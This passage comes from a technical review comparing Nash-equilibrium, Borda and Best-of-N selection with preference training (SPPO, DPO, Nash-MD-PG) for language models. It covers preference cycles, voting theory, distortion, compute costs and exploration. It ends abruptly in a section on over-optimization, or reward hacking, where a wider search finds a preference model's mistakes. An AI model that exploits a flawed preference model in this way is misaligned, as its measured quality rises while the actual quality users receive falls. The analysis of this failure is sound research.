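| TLDR | 72.5% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 67.9% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 45.7% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

Borda selection achieved between 88% and 96% of Best-of-Nash's improvement over the base model. Best-of-Nash beat it on all three datasets, but only by 0.9 to 3.1 points. Nash Mirror Descent did slightly worse than Borda selection on HelpSteer2. With 100 prompts per dataset, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

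Hosseini and colleagues then checked how often the methods had to agree. In 73.8% of 64-response samples, the Borda winner was also a Condorcet winner according to the preference model, so all three methods would return the same response. They don't say which dataset this figure comes from. They also don't report how many of the other 26.2% had a different Condorcet winner and how many had none, so cycles at the top could be much rarer than 26.2%.

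They argue that this agreement is a property of the data and doesn't make the equilibrium redundant, because rules that pick the highest score have no guarantee in the remaining cases. They are right about the guarantees. A response that always beats 62 of its 63 rivals and always loses to the other one has an average win rate of 98.4%, but its duality gap is 1, the worst possible. Best-of-Nash rules this out among the samples, at least according to the preference model.

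However, the experiment wasn't designed to detect this advantage. Against a fixed reference answer, some single response always does at least as well as any mixture, so being hard to exploit doesn't raise a mixed equilibrium's score. The averages also include samples where the methods can't differ, which makes the g
ap between them look smaller. If the 26.2% figure applied to UltraFeedback, the overall gap of 3.1 points would mean an advantage of about 12 points on the samples where the choices can differ. That would be worth having, but establishing it would take far more prompts.

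### A reward model against a preference model

Hosseini and colleagues also compared Best-of-Nash with ordinary Best-of-N on HelpSteer2. They trained a Bradley-Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model on the same comparisons, starting from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 network. For each prompt, both methods chose among 128 responses from LLaMA3-SFT. A random response had an expected win rate of 47.0%, the Best-of-N choice 64.0% and the Best-of-Nash choice 68.0%.

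The four-point difference may come from the preference model rather than the equilibrium, because the two selectors differ in both. A network that takes two responses as input together may compare them more accurately, as Munos and colleagues' preference model did by about two percentage points on summaries. Averaging may also help, because some errors cancel out across the 127 pairwise predictions for each response. By contrast, choosing the highest of 128 scores from a reward model favors responses that the model happens to overrate.

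Borda selection with the pairwise model would have both of these advantages without solving a game, but this test didn't include it. In the control with 64 samples, the equilibrium added 0.9 points on HelpSteer2. If it added about as much here, roughly three of the four points came from the preference model. This estimate is rough because the models and sample sizes differ. Also, if the test used 100 prompts like the others, the whole difference is four extra wins.

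Differences between trained models are similarly hard to attribute to their targets. Zhang and Ranganath report that a method's success at optimizing its objective predicted performance better than did choices that change the objective's solution.

### What an average leaves out

Huang and colleagues use a theorem about symmetric games to split preferences into a ranking and a cyclic part. For a finite set of responses, the log-odds that y beats z can be written as

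s(y, z) = f(y) − f(z) + c(y, z),

where f(y) is the average log-odds of y against all the candidates, including itself. The remainder, c, averages to zero for every response, so it doesn't favor any response overall. There is only one way to make this split.

In the earlier three-response example, f is 0.11 for y1, 0 for y3 and −0.11 for y2, so it barely separates the responses. The cyclic part adds 0.70 to the log-odds of y1 over y3, y3 over y2 and y2 over y1. It accounts for 95% of the sum of the squared log-odds.

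The same algebra works for win probabilities minus one half. In that case, f ranks responses by their Borda scores, so Borda selection uses only f, while an equilibrium also uses the cyclic part, c. In the color example, c accounts for 31% of the squared margins even though the majority preferences have no cycle. A large cyclic part can therefore mean that the preferences contain a cycle or that one response beats another head-to-head but does worse on average.

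Huang and colleagues report that their preference model, built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma network, improved results on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 1.23%. They emphasize its results on the benchmark's Ties category, but those results aren't evidence of cycles, because a reward model can represent a tie by giving two responses equal scores. They trained language models on the ranking first and introduced the cyclic part gradually. Their best model beat ones trained with SPPO on a Bradley-Terry or General Preference Model, but its training method also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the preference model.

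### Cycles, noise and mixed populations

An apparent cycle can arise by chance from sampling. Suppose that preferences fit Bradley-Terry exactly, with y1 beating y2 60% of the time and y2 beating y3 60% of the time. Then y1 beats y3 69% of the time. If one person votes on each pair, the three votes form a cycle 22% of the time. With 25 votes per pair, the three majorities form a cycle only about 4% of the time.

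More votes don't remove a systematic bias. Suppose y1, y2 and y3 have scores of 0, 0.06 and 0.12, and a judge adds 0.1 to the log-odds of whichever response it reads first. If the lower-numbered response always comes first, y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1. The cycle comes entirely from the order of presentation. Hosseini and colleagues queried each pair in only one order, so some of their samples without a Condorcet winner could have arisen this way.

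A preference game uses only population averages, so it treats a cycle that comes from a mixed population like any other. The source still matters in practice, because a developer who can tell which group a user belongs to can use that group's own ranking, which has no cycle. A mixed population also doesn't have to produce a cycle. The 60/40 population from the previous section contains two rankings, but A is a Condorcet winner.

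Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tried to separate noise from mixtures in the choices of seven open-weight language models. Each model repeatedly compared pairs from four sets of 50 items, in both orders and with four different prompts. Two tasks had factual answers: which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. In the other two, the models chose which joke is funnier and which person a runaway car should kill, using dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment.

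The researchers measured how far the choices departed from strong stochastic transitivity, then simulated how large the departures would be if a model had one score per item plus independent noise. In nearly every case, noise around a single ranking couldn't explain the results. Significant departures remained when they analyzed each prompt and presentation order separately. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

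This is good evidence against a single noisy ranking, but it doesn't show how common cycles are. The color example would fail the same test even though it contains no cycle. With enough repeated comparisons, a test can also detect violations too small to change which response wins.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model in which each choice comes from one of several Bradley-Terry rankings. This model often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. They summarized the result as an effective number of rankings, which is 1 when one ranking has all the weight. Human answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas had an effective number of 2.57. On the same task, language models ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, although the fitting procedure was less reliable when it had to recover five rankings.

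The results on the factual tasks are a reason to be cautious about interpreting these rankings as values. Cities have one correct order by population, yet the effective number for OLMo 3 7B on that task was 4.86. Patchy knowledge seems a more likely explanation than several coherent opinions about which cities are large. Patchy knowledge could also affect how a language model judges responses, so a cycle in its judgments may tell us little about people's preferences.

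Inconsistent judges also affect evaluation. Chawla and colleagues cite 2025 work by Xu and colleagues, who found that language-model judges have non-transitive preferences and that the resulting rankings of models depend on the baseline. A benchmark that compares every model with one baseline could therefore rank two models differently if it used another baseline. In Guan and Du's tournaments, however, individual judges' preferences rarely formed cycles.

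Researchers could test directly whether the equilibrium improves on the Borda score by collecting human votes on the samples where Borda selection and Best-of-Nash disagree, with several people comparing each pair in both orders. A preference of 55% is two standard errors away from a tie after 400 votes, so checking a three-way cycle of preferences that size would take about 1,200. Researchers could then use a separate set of votes to measure how often the strongest sampled opponent beats each method's policy. If the Borda choice regularly lost to some rival and the equilibrium didn't, that would show the extra computation is useful. Ordinary preference data isn't enough for this test because, as Halpern and colleagues note, it covers only a sparse set of comparisons from a small subset of evaluators.

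### The argument from voting theory

Maura-Rivero and colleagues make a case for equilibria that doesn't depend on how often cycles occur. They argue that any method for combining conflicting preferences is a voting rule, so developers should choose one that returns the majority's favorite when there is one, returns a Condorcet winner when there is one, and doesn't let an irrelevant third option decide between two others. Reward training fails all three tests in the color example. The Nash policy, or maximal lottery, passes the first two and satisfies a probabilistic version of the third. They also cite Brandl and Brandt's theorem that, when rules may choose at random, maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets the main requirements of Arrow's impossibility theorem.

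Blue may not be the better answer in the color example, though. Everyone ranks red first or second, while two of the five people rank blue last. Suppose the three who prefer blue rate it 1 out of 1 and red 0.9, while the other two rate red 1 and blue 0. Red's average rating is then 0.94 and blue's is 0.6. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's tendency to select broadly acceptable answers as favoring compromise, although critics complain that it favors bland answers.

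A maximal lottery also represents disagreement less well than it may appear to. It gives all the probability to a Condorcet winner, even one with the narrowest majority. Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that it returns a distribution over a few options when people are divided among them, but this is true only when there is a cycle or an exact tie.

Close contests make the lottery sensitive to paraphrases too. Exact copies don't affect it, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however similar they are. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer A to B, and someone adds a slightly better wording of B that 50.1% prefer to A. All the probability moves from A to the new wording of B. Borda scores have a different problem with copies, because adding many versions of one answer changes every other answer's average.

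The exact mixture also depends on what the players maximize. Zhang and Ranganath question whether the plain win probability is the only sensible payoff. If the players in the three-response example cared only about which response has majority support, not the size of the majority, the equilibrium probabilities would be 1/3 each instead of 0.383, 0.383 and 0.233. Both payoffs lead to the Condorcet winner if there is one.

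### How much satisfaction each method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the methods by average satisfaction, which does take the strength of preferences into account. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between y and z according to a personal Bradley-Terry model:

probability of choosing y = σ( λ · [ u(y) − u(z) ] ).

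A larger λ means users more reliably choose the response they value more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, between the highest average utility any policy could achieve and the average utility of the policy the method returns. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of the highest possible average utility.

Suppose that λ = 5 and there are two responses, A and B. In one group, 19% of users value B at 1 and A at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0.1 and B at 0. The first group chooses B 99.3% of the time. The second group has a much weaker preference, so it chooses A only 62% of the time. A therefore wins 50.5% of comparisons, and the Nash policy always returns it. But the average utility is 0.081 for A and 0.19 for B, so the Nash policy achieves less than half of the highest possible average utility.

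Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(λ/2) · (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ)),

which is 2.53 when λ = 5. The Nash policy's distortion matches this lower bound for large λ. The table shows how the worst case grows with λ.

| Method | No limit on distance from μ | KL divergence from μ limited |
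|---|---|---|
| Nash policy | about λ/2 | about λ/2 |
| Reward training or DPO | at least about λ, at most proportional to λ² | at least exponential in λ |

When the KL divergence is limited, each method is compared only with policies within the same limit. The Nash policy's guarantee holds for any reference policy and any way of choosing the pairs to compare. Reward training can have unbounded distortion, even at a fixed λ, if the choice of one response in a pair depends on the other.

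These results support using an equilibrium more strongly for training than for selection. Training normally limits the policy's distance from μ, and under that limit reward training can do exponentially worse than an equilibrium. Best-of-Nash solves a game among the samples without such a limit, and in that setting the proven gap between an equilibrium and a Borda choice may be as small as a factor of two.

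A worst-case result also doesn't show which method does better on ordinary prompts. Gölz and colleagues analyze one prompt at a time and assume that the policy can take any form within the limit, so the comparison leaves out errors from training a neural network. Their guarantee weakens as users become more decisive, because the randomness in people's choices carries the information about how strong their preferences are. At λ = 20, the method is guaranteed only about a tenth of the achievable average utility. If people always choose the response they value more, no rule, even a randomized one, can keep its distortion below a fixed bound as the number of responses grows.

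Developers could also collect more than one comparison from each person. With only one, a population in which everyone is indifferent looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe theoretical results in which two comparisons per person are enough, under some conditions, to identify the types of user in the population. A developer could then maximize average utility, or a measure that gives more weight to the least satisfied users. Where strength of preference matters, asking each annotator a second question might help more than replacing a score with an equilibrium.

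## Training and selection compared on results and cost

A developer with a good preference model can use it to train a language model or to select among its responses. The choice depends on which use improves the responses more and how much computation each takes. Hosseini and colleagues compared the two uses directly with a small model and found that selection did better. In an earlier experiment with a different preference model, training did better.

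### The direct test

Hosseini and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B as the base model and the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3-PM as the preference model for both training and selection. For training, they fine-tuned the base model with Nash-MD-PG for one pass through HelpSteer2. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.01, and the reference policy had a weight of 0.5 in the opponent's mixture. For selection, they ran Best-of-Nash and Nash Mirror Descent on 64 responses from the unchanged base model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then compared each method's responses with the dataset's reference answers.

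| Method | Wins | Draws | Losses | Expected win rate | Wins as a share of wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.0% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 14.0% | 55.0% | 31.0% | 41.5% | 31.1% |
| Best-of-Nash | 29.0% | 43.0% | 28.0% | 50.5% | 50.9% |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 33.0% | 38.0% | 29.0% | 52.0% | 53.2% |

The paper's text reports an expected win rate of 40.5% and a draw rate of 59% for the trained model, but the wins and draws in its table give an expected win rate of 41.5%. The text's two figures are consistent if the model won 11% of its comparisons and lost 30%, so they may come from a different run. The difference is too small to change the ranking.

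Hosseini and colleagues point out that training mostly turned losses into draws, while selection raised the share of outright wins. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to answer A or B, so a draw means that it chose the same position, first or second, in both orders. Training therefore produced fewer responses that were clearly worse than the reference answer but hardly any more that were clearly better, whereas selection more than doubled the number of clearly better ones.

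The paper concludes that selection made better use of the preference model than training did, but limits the claim to "this model scale and training budget".

### How strong the evidence is

The paper says that its evaluations use 100 prompts per dataset. (The decimals in the base model's row require more than 100 comparisons. Three responses to each prompt would fit.) Each comparison scores 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss, so we can calculate the variance from the table. It is 0.105 for Nash-MD-PG and 0.143 for Best-of-Nash. If the two sets of scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is

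√( (0.105 + 0.143) / 100 ) = 0.050,

or 5.0 percentage points. The 9-point lead of Best-of-Nash is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. For Nash Mirror Descent, the lead is 10.5 points and the standard error 5.1, which puts it just past the threshold.

These leads aren't independent evidence, because the two selection algorithms should return nearly the same policy. However, all the methods answered the same prompts, so a paired analysis would probably give smaller standard errors. If the scores of Nash-MD-PG and Best-of-Nash had a correlation of 0.3 across prompts, the standard error would fall to 4.2 points and the 9-point lead would be significant.

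Selection beat the base model by more than 16 points, which is over three standard errors, so it almost certainly helped. Training improved on the base model by 7.3 points, which is less than two standard errors. Selection probably helped more than this training run did.

None of these calculations accounts for variation between training runs. The paper reports one run, with one set of training parameters, on one small model. Another learning rate or more epochs might have given a noticeably better or worse result, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

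### How much computation each method used

The test also didn't match training and selection on computation. LLaMA3-PM has about 13 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B and reads two responses at a time. By a rough estimate that ignores prompt length, each comparison takes about 27 times as much computation as generating one response with Qwen3-0.6B. Best-of-Nash makes 2,016 comparisons for each prompt, so selecting a single answer takes about 54,000 times as much computation as generating one response.

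A training step on one prompt takes much less arithmetic than running Best-of-Nash on one. The model generates a response (1 unit), the mixture of two models generates the opponent's response (2 units), and LLaMA3-PM compares them (27 units). Calculating the response's probability under the reference policy takes another unit, and the gradient step takes about 3, for a total of about 34. If the epoch covered 10,000 prompts, the training run took about 340,000 units, roughly what Best-of-Nash used on six of the test prompts. Over 100 test prompts, Best-of-Nash used about 16 times as much arithmetic as the training run.

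The limit Hosseini and colleagues place on their claim is serious, because their training budget was tiny compared with their selection budget. Still, more training might not have closed the gap. They also didn't run selection on the trained model's responses, so the experiment can't show whether the two gains would add up.

### The comparison with a DPO model

Hosseini and colleagues also compared selecting among responses from LLaMA3-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, with using LLaMA3-DPO, a version of that model fine-tuned with DPO. On the summarization dataset TLDR, they say that selection matched the DPO model's expected win rate with a reasonable number of samples, but elsewhere they say that at N = 64, Best-of-Nash was "approaching" that rate, with 73.5%. The experiment used 100 prompts, too few to distinguish a match from a deficit of a few points.

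Hosseini and colleagues infer that selection can substitute for fine-tuning when the preference model is strong enough. The result shows that a developer with LLaMA3-SFT and LLaMA3-PM could get summaries about as good as the DPO model's without any training. It is weaker evidence about which route makes better use of a preference model, because the DPO model learned from different preference data, HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback. The researchers leave both datasets out of the comparison because they consider including them unfair. But testing on TLDR puts the DPO model at a disadvantage, since it has to apply what it learned from general instructions to summaries of Reddit posts, while selection uses LLaMA3-PM to judge the actual summaries.

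DPO and Best-of-Nash also have different targets. DPO assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, whereas Best-of-Nash computes an equilibrium. A fair test would be to train LLaMA3-SFT on TLDR prompts, using comparisons from LLaMA3-PM.

### Selecting from a trained model

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), which introduced the SPPO training method, tests a model with neither training nor selection, with each alone, and with both. The researchers used PairRM, the 0.4-billion-parameter preference model, for both training and selection. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts in three rounds, using a third of the prompts in each. For every prompt, the current model wrote five responses, and training used the ones that PairRM ranked highest and lowest.

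For selection, the researchers drew 16 responses and used PairRM to choose one. In training, they scored each response by its average log-odds against the others. If they scored the 16 responses the same way, their selection method was close to Borda selection and didn't involve solving a game. The difference from Best-of-Nash probably matters little, since Borda selection did nearly as well in the earlier control experiment.

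The table gives length-adjusted and raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compared each response with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 prompts. The last row shows a model that Snorkel, a data company, trained from the same base model with iterative DPO and PairRM.

| Model | Adjusted, one response | Adjusted, best of 16 | Raw, one response | Raw, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.1% | 22.5% | 14.7% | 17.9% |
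| SPPO, round 1 | 24.8% | 28.7% | 23.5% | 27.8% |
| SPPO, round 2 | 26.9% | 31.2% | 27.6% | 32.1% |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.5% | 32.1% | 31.0% | 34.9% |
| Snorkel's DPO model | 26.4% | 30.0% | 30.2% | 34.9% |

Training produced better results than selection in this comparison. A single response from the final SPPO model scored 6.1 points higher than the best of 16 from the base model on the adjusted measure, and 13.1 points higher on the raw one. The raw lead is about six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Part of that lead comes from length. The SPPO model's responses averaged 2,163 characters, compared with 1,676 for the base model's responses and 1,529 for those selected from them. Still, after only one round of SPPO training, a single response from the model beat the base model's best of 16 on both measures.

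Combining training and selection gains about as much as the sum of their separate gains. On the adjusted measure, training alone added 11.4 points and selection alone added 5.3, for a sum of 16.8, while the combination added 15.0. On the raw measure, the combination added slightly more than the sum. Similarly, Pásztor and colleagues' Nash-MD-PG model gained about as much from extra samples as the base model did. A developer who has already trained a model can therefore still expect selection to help, at least with models like these.

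In the table, selecting among 16 responses from the round 1 model scored about the same on the adjusted measure as a single response from the round 3 model, so selection helped about as much as two more rounds of training. On the raw measure, it helped about as much as one more round.

The SPPO paper argues that training had not overoptimized against PairRM, because selecting responses with PairRM still improved the final model's results. This shows only that PairRM could still pick better-than-average responses from the trained model. It doesn't rule out that training had also reinforced some of PairRM's errors in every response.

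### The training method matters too

The SPPO paper also trained the same base model with iterative DPO and iterative IPO, using the same prompts and preference model. After three rounds, the adjusted win rates were 22.3% for DPO and 20.1% for IPO, slightly below the 22.5% from selecting among 16 responses of the base model. Both methods had peaked in earlier rounds, at 24.2% and 23.8%, slightly above selection. Judged by these two methods alone, training did about as well as selection.

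*S-SPPO* (2026) changes SPPO to give PairRM's preference less weight when two responses mean nearly the same thing, and adds a penalty that keeps the model's internal representations of the two responses apart. With the same base model, it reached 30.8% after three rounds, 2.3 points above SPPO. Final results for these four training methods ranged from 20.1% to 30.8%. That range is wider than the 6.1-point difference between SPPO and selection, so it is hard to draw a conclusion about training in general from any one method.

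The judge also affects the size of the gain. When *S-SPPO* rescored the base model and the released SPPO model with a GPT-4 Turbo judge, the adjusted improvement from three rounds of training rose from 11.4 points to 16.1. We can compare training and selection within one experiment, but adding gains from different papers would be unreliable.

Researchers sometimes evaluate a preference model by using it for selection instead of training, because selection takes less computation. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Bradley-Terry models of up to 72 billion parameters on comparisons from public forums. They used Best-of-N as an alternative to reinforcement learning in their benchmark tests, citing earlier studies in which it was competitive with training and more stable. They separately used their preference models in a reinforcement learning pipeline. Selection is a sensible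 way to compare preference models, because the result depends only on how each one ranks the samples. But in the experiments with PairRM, the gain from selection didn't depend on the training method, so it couldn't have predicted that SPPO would improve the base model by 11.4 points and iterative IPO by 3.0.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The SPPO experiment used more training data than the direct test. It used 60,000 prompts and 300,000 sampled responses over three rounds, while the direct test used one epoch of HelpSteer2. It also selected from fewer samples, 16 instead of 64. Using 64 samples might have narrowed SPPO's lead, but would have closed it only by more than doubling the gain from selection.

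The relative sizes of the models may also matter. In the direct test, the preference model had 13 times as many parameters as the language model, while in the SPPO experiment the language model had more than 17 times as many as the preference model. A large preference model may recognize good responses that a small language model writes only occasionally. Selection can use the preference model's knowledge on every prompt, whereas training has to fit as much of it as possible into the language model's parameters. A small preference model presumably makes more mistakes about particular responses. These mistakes can mislead selection on each prompt, but unrelated ones partly cancel in training because the language model learns from thousands of prompts.

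That would explain both results, but neither experiment varied the sizes, and one finding is evidence against it. When Hosseini and colleagues selected TLDR summaries from LLaMA3-SFT, PairRM did about as well as LLaMA3-PM. If the preference model's size mattered that much for selection, we would expect a larger difference, at least on tasks harder than summarization.

### When training pays for itself

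Training costs a lot once and then nothing extra per answer, apart from any increase in length. Selection costs little to set up but adds to the cost of every answer. As an illustration, suppose that training costs 10 million units and that one comparison costs as much as generating one response, which is one unit. Any method has to generate at least one response, so Best-of-Nash with 64 samples adds 63 generations and 2,016 comparisons, or 2,079 units per prompt. Training then becomes cheaper after

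10,000,000 / 2,079 ≈ 4,800 prompts.

The other selectors take much longer to reach that point.

| Selector | Extra generations | Comparisons | Extra units per prompt | Prompts before training is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-Nash, N = 64 | 63 | 2,016 | 2,079 | 4,800 |
| Knockout, then check the winner, N = 64 | 63 | 120 | 183 | 55,000 |
| Best-of-Nash, N = 16 | 15 | 120 | 135 | 74,000 |
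| Knockout, N = 64 | 63 | 63 | 126 | 79,000 |

Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons can require a huge amount of computation, and they suggest choosing pairs actively as future work. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) already uses fewer comparisons for its pairwise Best-of-N results. It compares responses sequentially, which takes as many comparisons as a knockout.

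The assumption that a comparison uses one unit is rarely accurate. In the direct test, a comparison used about 27 units, which would reduce the figure of 4,800 prompts to about 180. When PairRM compares responses from a 7-billion-parameter model, each one uses about 0.11 units, which raises the figure to about 34,000.

We estimate that the SPPO experiment itself used about 850,000 units of compute. Generating five responses to each of 60,000 prompts took 300,000 units, and PairRM's comparisons took about 70,000, assuming one query per pair. The model selected in each round had trained for one epoch, which took about 4 units for each of the two responses per prompt, or 480,000 in total. Selecting from 16 responses with PairRM adds about 29 units per prompt, so training used less compute overall after about 30,000 prompts, and it also gave better responses. If the developer had to try ten full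 training runs to find good settings, training would use less compute only after about 300,000 prompts.

A popular service would quickly pass either number, so selecting on every prompt makes sense there mainly as an addition to training, and only if the extra few points are worth many times the cost of a single response. A small organization that answers a few hundred difficult questions a month might never recover the cost of training.

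Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, point out that developers who train have to retrain the language model whenever human preferences are updated, while those who select need only a new reward model. In the first illustration, training would therefore be cheaper than Best-of-Nash only if at least 4,800 prompts arrived between updates. Developers can also reserve selection for the prompts where quality matters most. If only 1% of prompts call for it, training would be cheaper only if at least 480,000 prompts arrived between updates.

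Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says preference training takes more compute, data and time than instruction fine-tuning but is crucial for developers who need the best possible performance. A developer who selects among responses does not have to train the language model but still has to pay for the human comparisons used to train the preference model.

### How costs grow with larger changes

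The compute needed for selection also depends on how far a developer wants to move from the base model. A selector can make a response at most N times as likely as it was under the base model, because the response has to appear among the N samples to be chosen. The KL divergence from the base model is therefore at most log N, which is 4.2 for 64 samples. Doubling that limit takes 4,096 (64²) samples, and comparing every pair would take about 8.4 million comparisons for a single answer.

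*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) cites a 2024 result that Best-of-N achieves the highest possible win rate against the base model for a given KL divergence, so no training method could do better on that measure. But a trained model can move farther from the base model without using more compute for each answer. This suggests using selection for small changes and training for large ones, or training the model first and then selecting from a few of its responses.

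A developer who distills selected responses into the model calculates the break-even point as for any other training method, but includes the cost of selection in the cost of training.

### An experiment that would settle it

A better experiment would use the same preference model in every condition and test the base model and several trained models, each with 1, 4, 16 and 64 samples. It would include both Best-of-Nash and Borda selection to separate the benefit of the equilibrium from the benefit of selection itself. The trained models should include one using Nash-MD-PG, one using a newer method such as SPPO, and one distilled from selected responses. Researchers would tune each on separate prompts within the same compute budget, then repeat the final training run at least three times.

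Researchers could test the explanation based on size by pairing a small and a large language model with a small and a large preference model. If selection wins mainly when the preference model is much larger than the language model, the results of the direct test and the SPPO experiment would no longer conflict.

The evaluation needs more prompts. An experiment with the same variances as the direct test would need about 2,200 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, or about 800 for a 5-point difference. A paired analysis would reduce both numbers. People, or judges unrelated to the preference model, should compare the methods' responses with each other as well as with a reference answer. The researchers should also control for response length.

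Researchers should also report total computation, including failed training runs and every comparison made during selection. The two routes can't be matched on computation in a single way, because the total for selection depends on how many prompts the developer expects to answer. Researchers could plot quality against total computation for 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million prompts. For a service that expects 1,000 prompts, the base model with 64 samples might well be the best choice even if training gives better single responses. At 10 million prompts, selection would have to produce much better responses than a trained model to justify the extra computation.

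## Unlikely responses and faulty preference models

Average win rates can hide prompts on which a method fails badly. Selection can return only what the base model wrote, so it fails when none of the samples is good. In the three-response example, suppose that y2 is never sampled. Best-of-Nash then compares y1 with y3 and always returns y1, although people prefer y2 over it 61.7% of the time. A better preference model wouldn't help, because y2 isn't among the responses being compared.

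A response with probability p appears at least once among N samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Probability of the response | Chance that it appears among 64 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance | Comparisons of every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 29 | 406 |
| 0.01 | 47.4% | 299 | 44,551 |
| 0.001 | 6.2% | 2,995 | 4,483,515 |

A response that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many samples to find and a hundred times as many comparisons. (For free text, p is the combined probability of every response that would be good enough, including different wordings of the same answer.)

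Suppose the base model gives y2 a probability of 0.01 and splits the rest equally between y1 and y3. In 52.6% of attempts, none of the 64 samples is y2, and Best-of-Nash returns y1. Over all attempts, an opponent that always answers y2 beats it 56.1% of the time, which gives a duality gap of 0.123. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that fine-tuning is still necessary when the base model gives good responses a negligible probability.

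### How training reaches rarer responses

Training can go further because each round starts from the policy that the last round produced. Under the distillation rule from earlier, a model draws two responses and learns to produce the winner. If everyone prefers y to any other response and y has probability q, the next policy produces it with probability 1 − (1 − q)², the chance of finding y in two samples. After k rounds, its probability equals the chance of finding it in 2^k samples from the original model, so six rounds match selection from 64 samples and ten rounds match selection from 1,024. If y starts at 0.1%, ten rounds raise its probability to 64%, and the trained model needs only one sample per answer.

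This assumes that each round fits the winners exactly, but in practice the model learns only from the responses sampled during training. The SPPO experiment sampled five responses to each of 60,000 prompts. If one response in 1,000 uses some better way of answering, about 300 of the 300,000 responses would use it, and the model could learn to answer that way on every prompt. But an equally rare response that is good only for its own prompt, such as one particular proof, would appear among five samples only 0.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% when selecting from 64. Training therefore finds rarer good responses than selection does mainly when what makes a response good carries over from one prompt to another.

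The KL penalty also limits how much the policy can favor an unlikely response. If y beats each of the other responses with probability w, and those responses tie with each other, the regularized Nash policy multiplies the odds of y by exp((w − 1/2)/τ). With w = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, the factor is 55, which raises a response's probability from 0.1% to 5.2%. With τ = 0.05, the factor is about 3,000, which raises the same response's probability to 75%.

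### Exploration in Nash training

A weaker penalty lets the equilibrium favor rarer responses, which are also harder to find by sampling. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* proves how badly this can affect INPO. It describes a game in which, if INPO uses batches of size n for T rounds and

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · exp( 1/(4τ) ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that INPO produces stays at least a fixed distance from equilibrium. For τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that covers any run with fewer than about 900 million samples. For τ = 0.0025, the default in the paper's own experiments, the figure is above 10^41. The result is a worst case, and at τ = 0.1 it doesn't rule out anything, but it shows that drawing new samples from the current policy doesn't guarantee adequate exploration.

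The paper's remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), adds an explorer policy whose job is to produce informative responses. ENPO considers alternative policies that fit the data collected so far about as well as the current policy π_t does. It looks for an explorer whose responses would separate π_t from one of these alternatives. More precisely, it picks the explorer and the alternative that maximize

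(disagreement on the explorer's responses)² / ( λ + total squared disagreement on the pairs already collected ),

where disagreement comes from the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities and λ is a positive constant. The algorithm then compares the explorer's responses with those of recent policies.

ENPO's total regret provably grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and doesn't grow exponentially in 1/τ. The guarantee requires a finite set of policies that contains nearly every update the algorithm might need. Round t also uses on the order of t³ comparisons, or about a million in the hundredth round. A variant, BENPO, reduces the growth of regret to log T, but it has to estimate a preference model and solve a whole game in every round.

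DENPO, the practical version for language models, replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation that takes little compute. Its lead over INPO at large step sizes could come from exploration or, just as plausibly, from its extra term for stability. The experiment can't separate the two because it measured benchmark scores and didn't count how often training discovered responses that the starting model rarely wrote. The lead also depended on the judge. On AlpacaEval, DENPO's best setting beat INPO's by 4.6 points with GPT-4o-mini but only 2.1 with GPT-4 Turbo.

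Deliberate exploration may also be unnecessary if comparisons of common responses reveal enough about rare ones. Lee and colleagues assume that preferences depend on a fixed list of features of each response, and that the available responses vary in every direction of the feature space. Under these assumptions, an algorithm that simply plays the equilibrium of its current estimate has regret that grows only as (log T)². *Efficient Exploration* objects that this result still depends exponentially on 1/τ under a KL penalty. The bound is proportional to 1/τ when coverage of the features is fixed, so the exponential dependence presumably comes from the coverage. Experiments would have to determine whether a language model's features cover a rare but excellent answer.

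### When a wider search finds the model's mistakes

Finding rare responses helps only if the preference model judges them correctly. In over-optimization, also called reward hacking, stronger search keeps raising the preference model's estimate of quality while actual quality falls.

Suppose everyone ranks responses the same way, and a preference model gets every comparison right except those involving one kind of flawed response. People like this kind least, but the model predicts that it beats every other response. The base model writes it once in 1,000 responses. A selector that draws N samples and returns the model's favorite will return the flawed response if it is among them. Otherwise, it returns the best sample, which beats a new ordinary response with probability N/(N + 1).

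| Samples N | Chance of a flawed response in the sample | Win rate the model predicts | Actual win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
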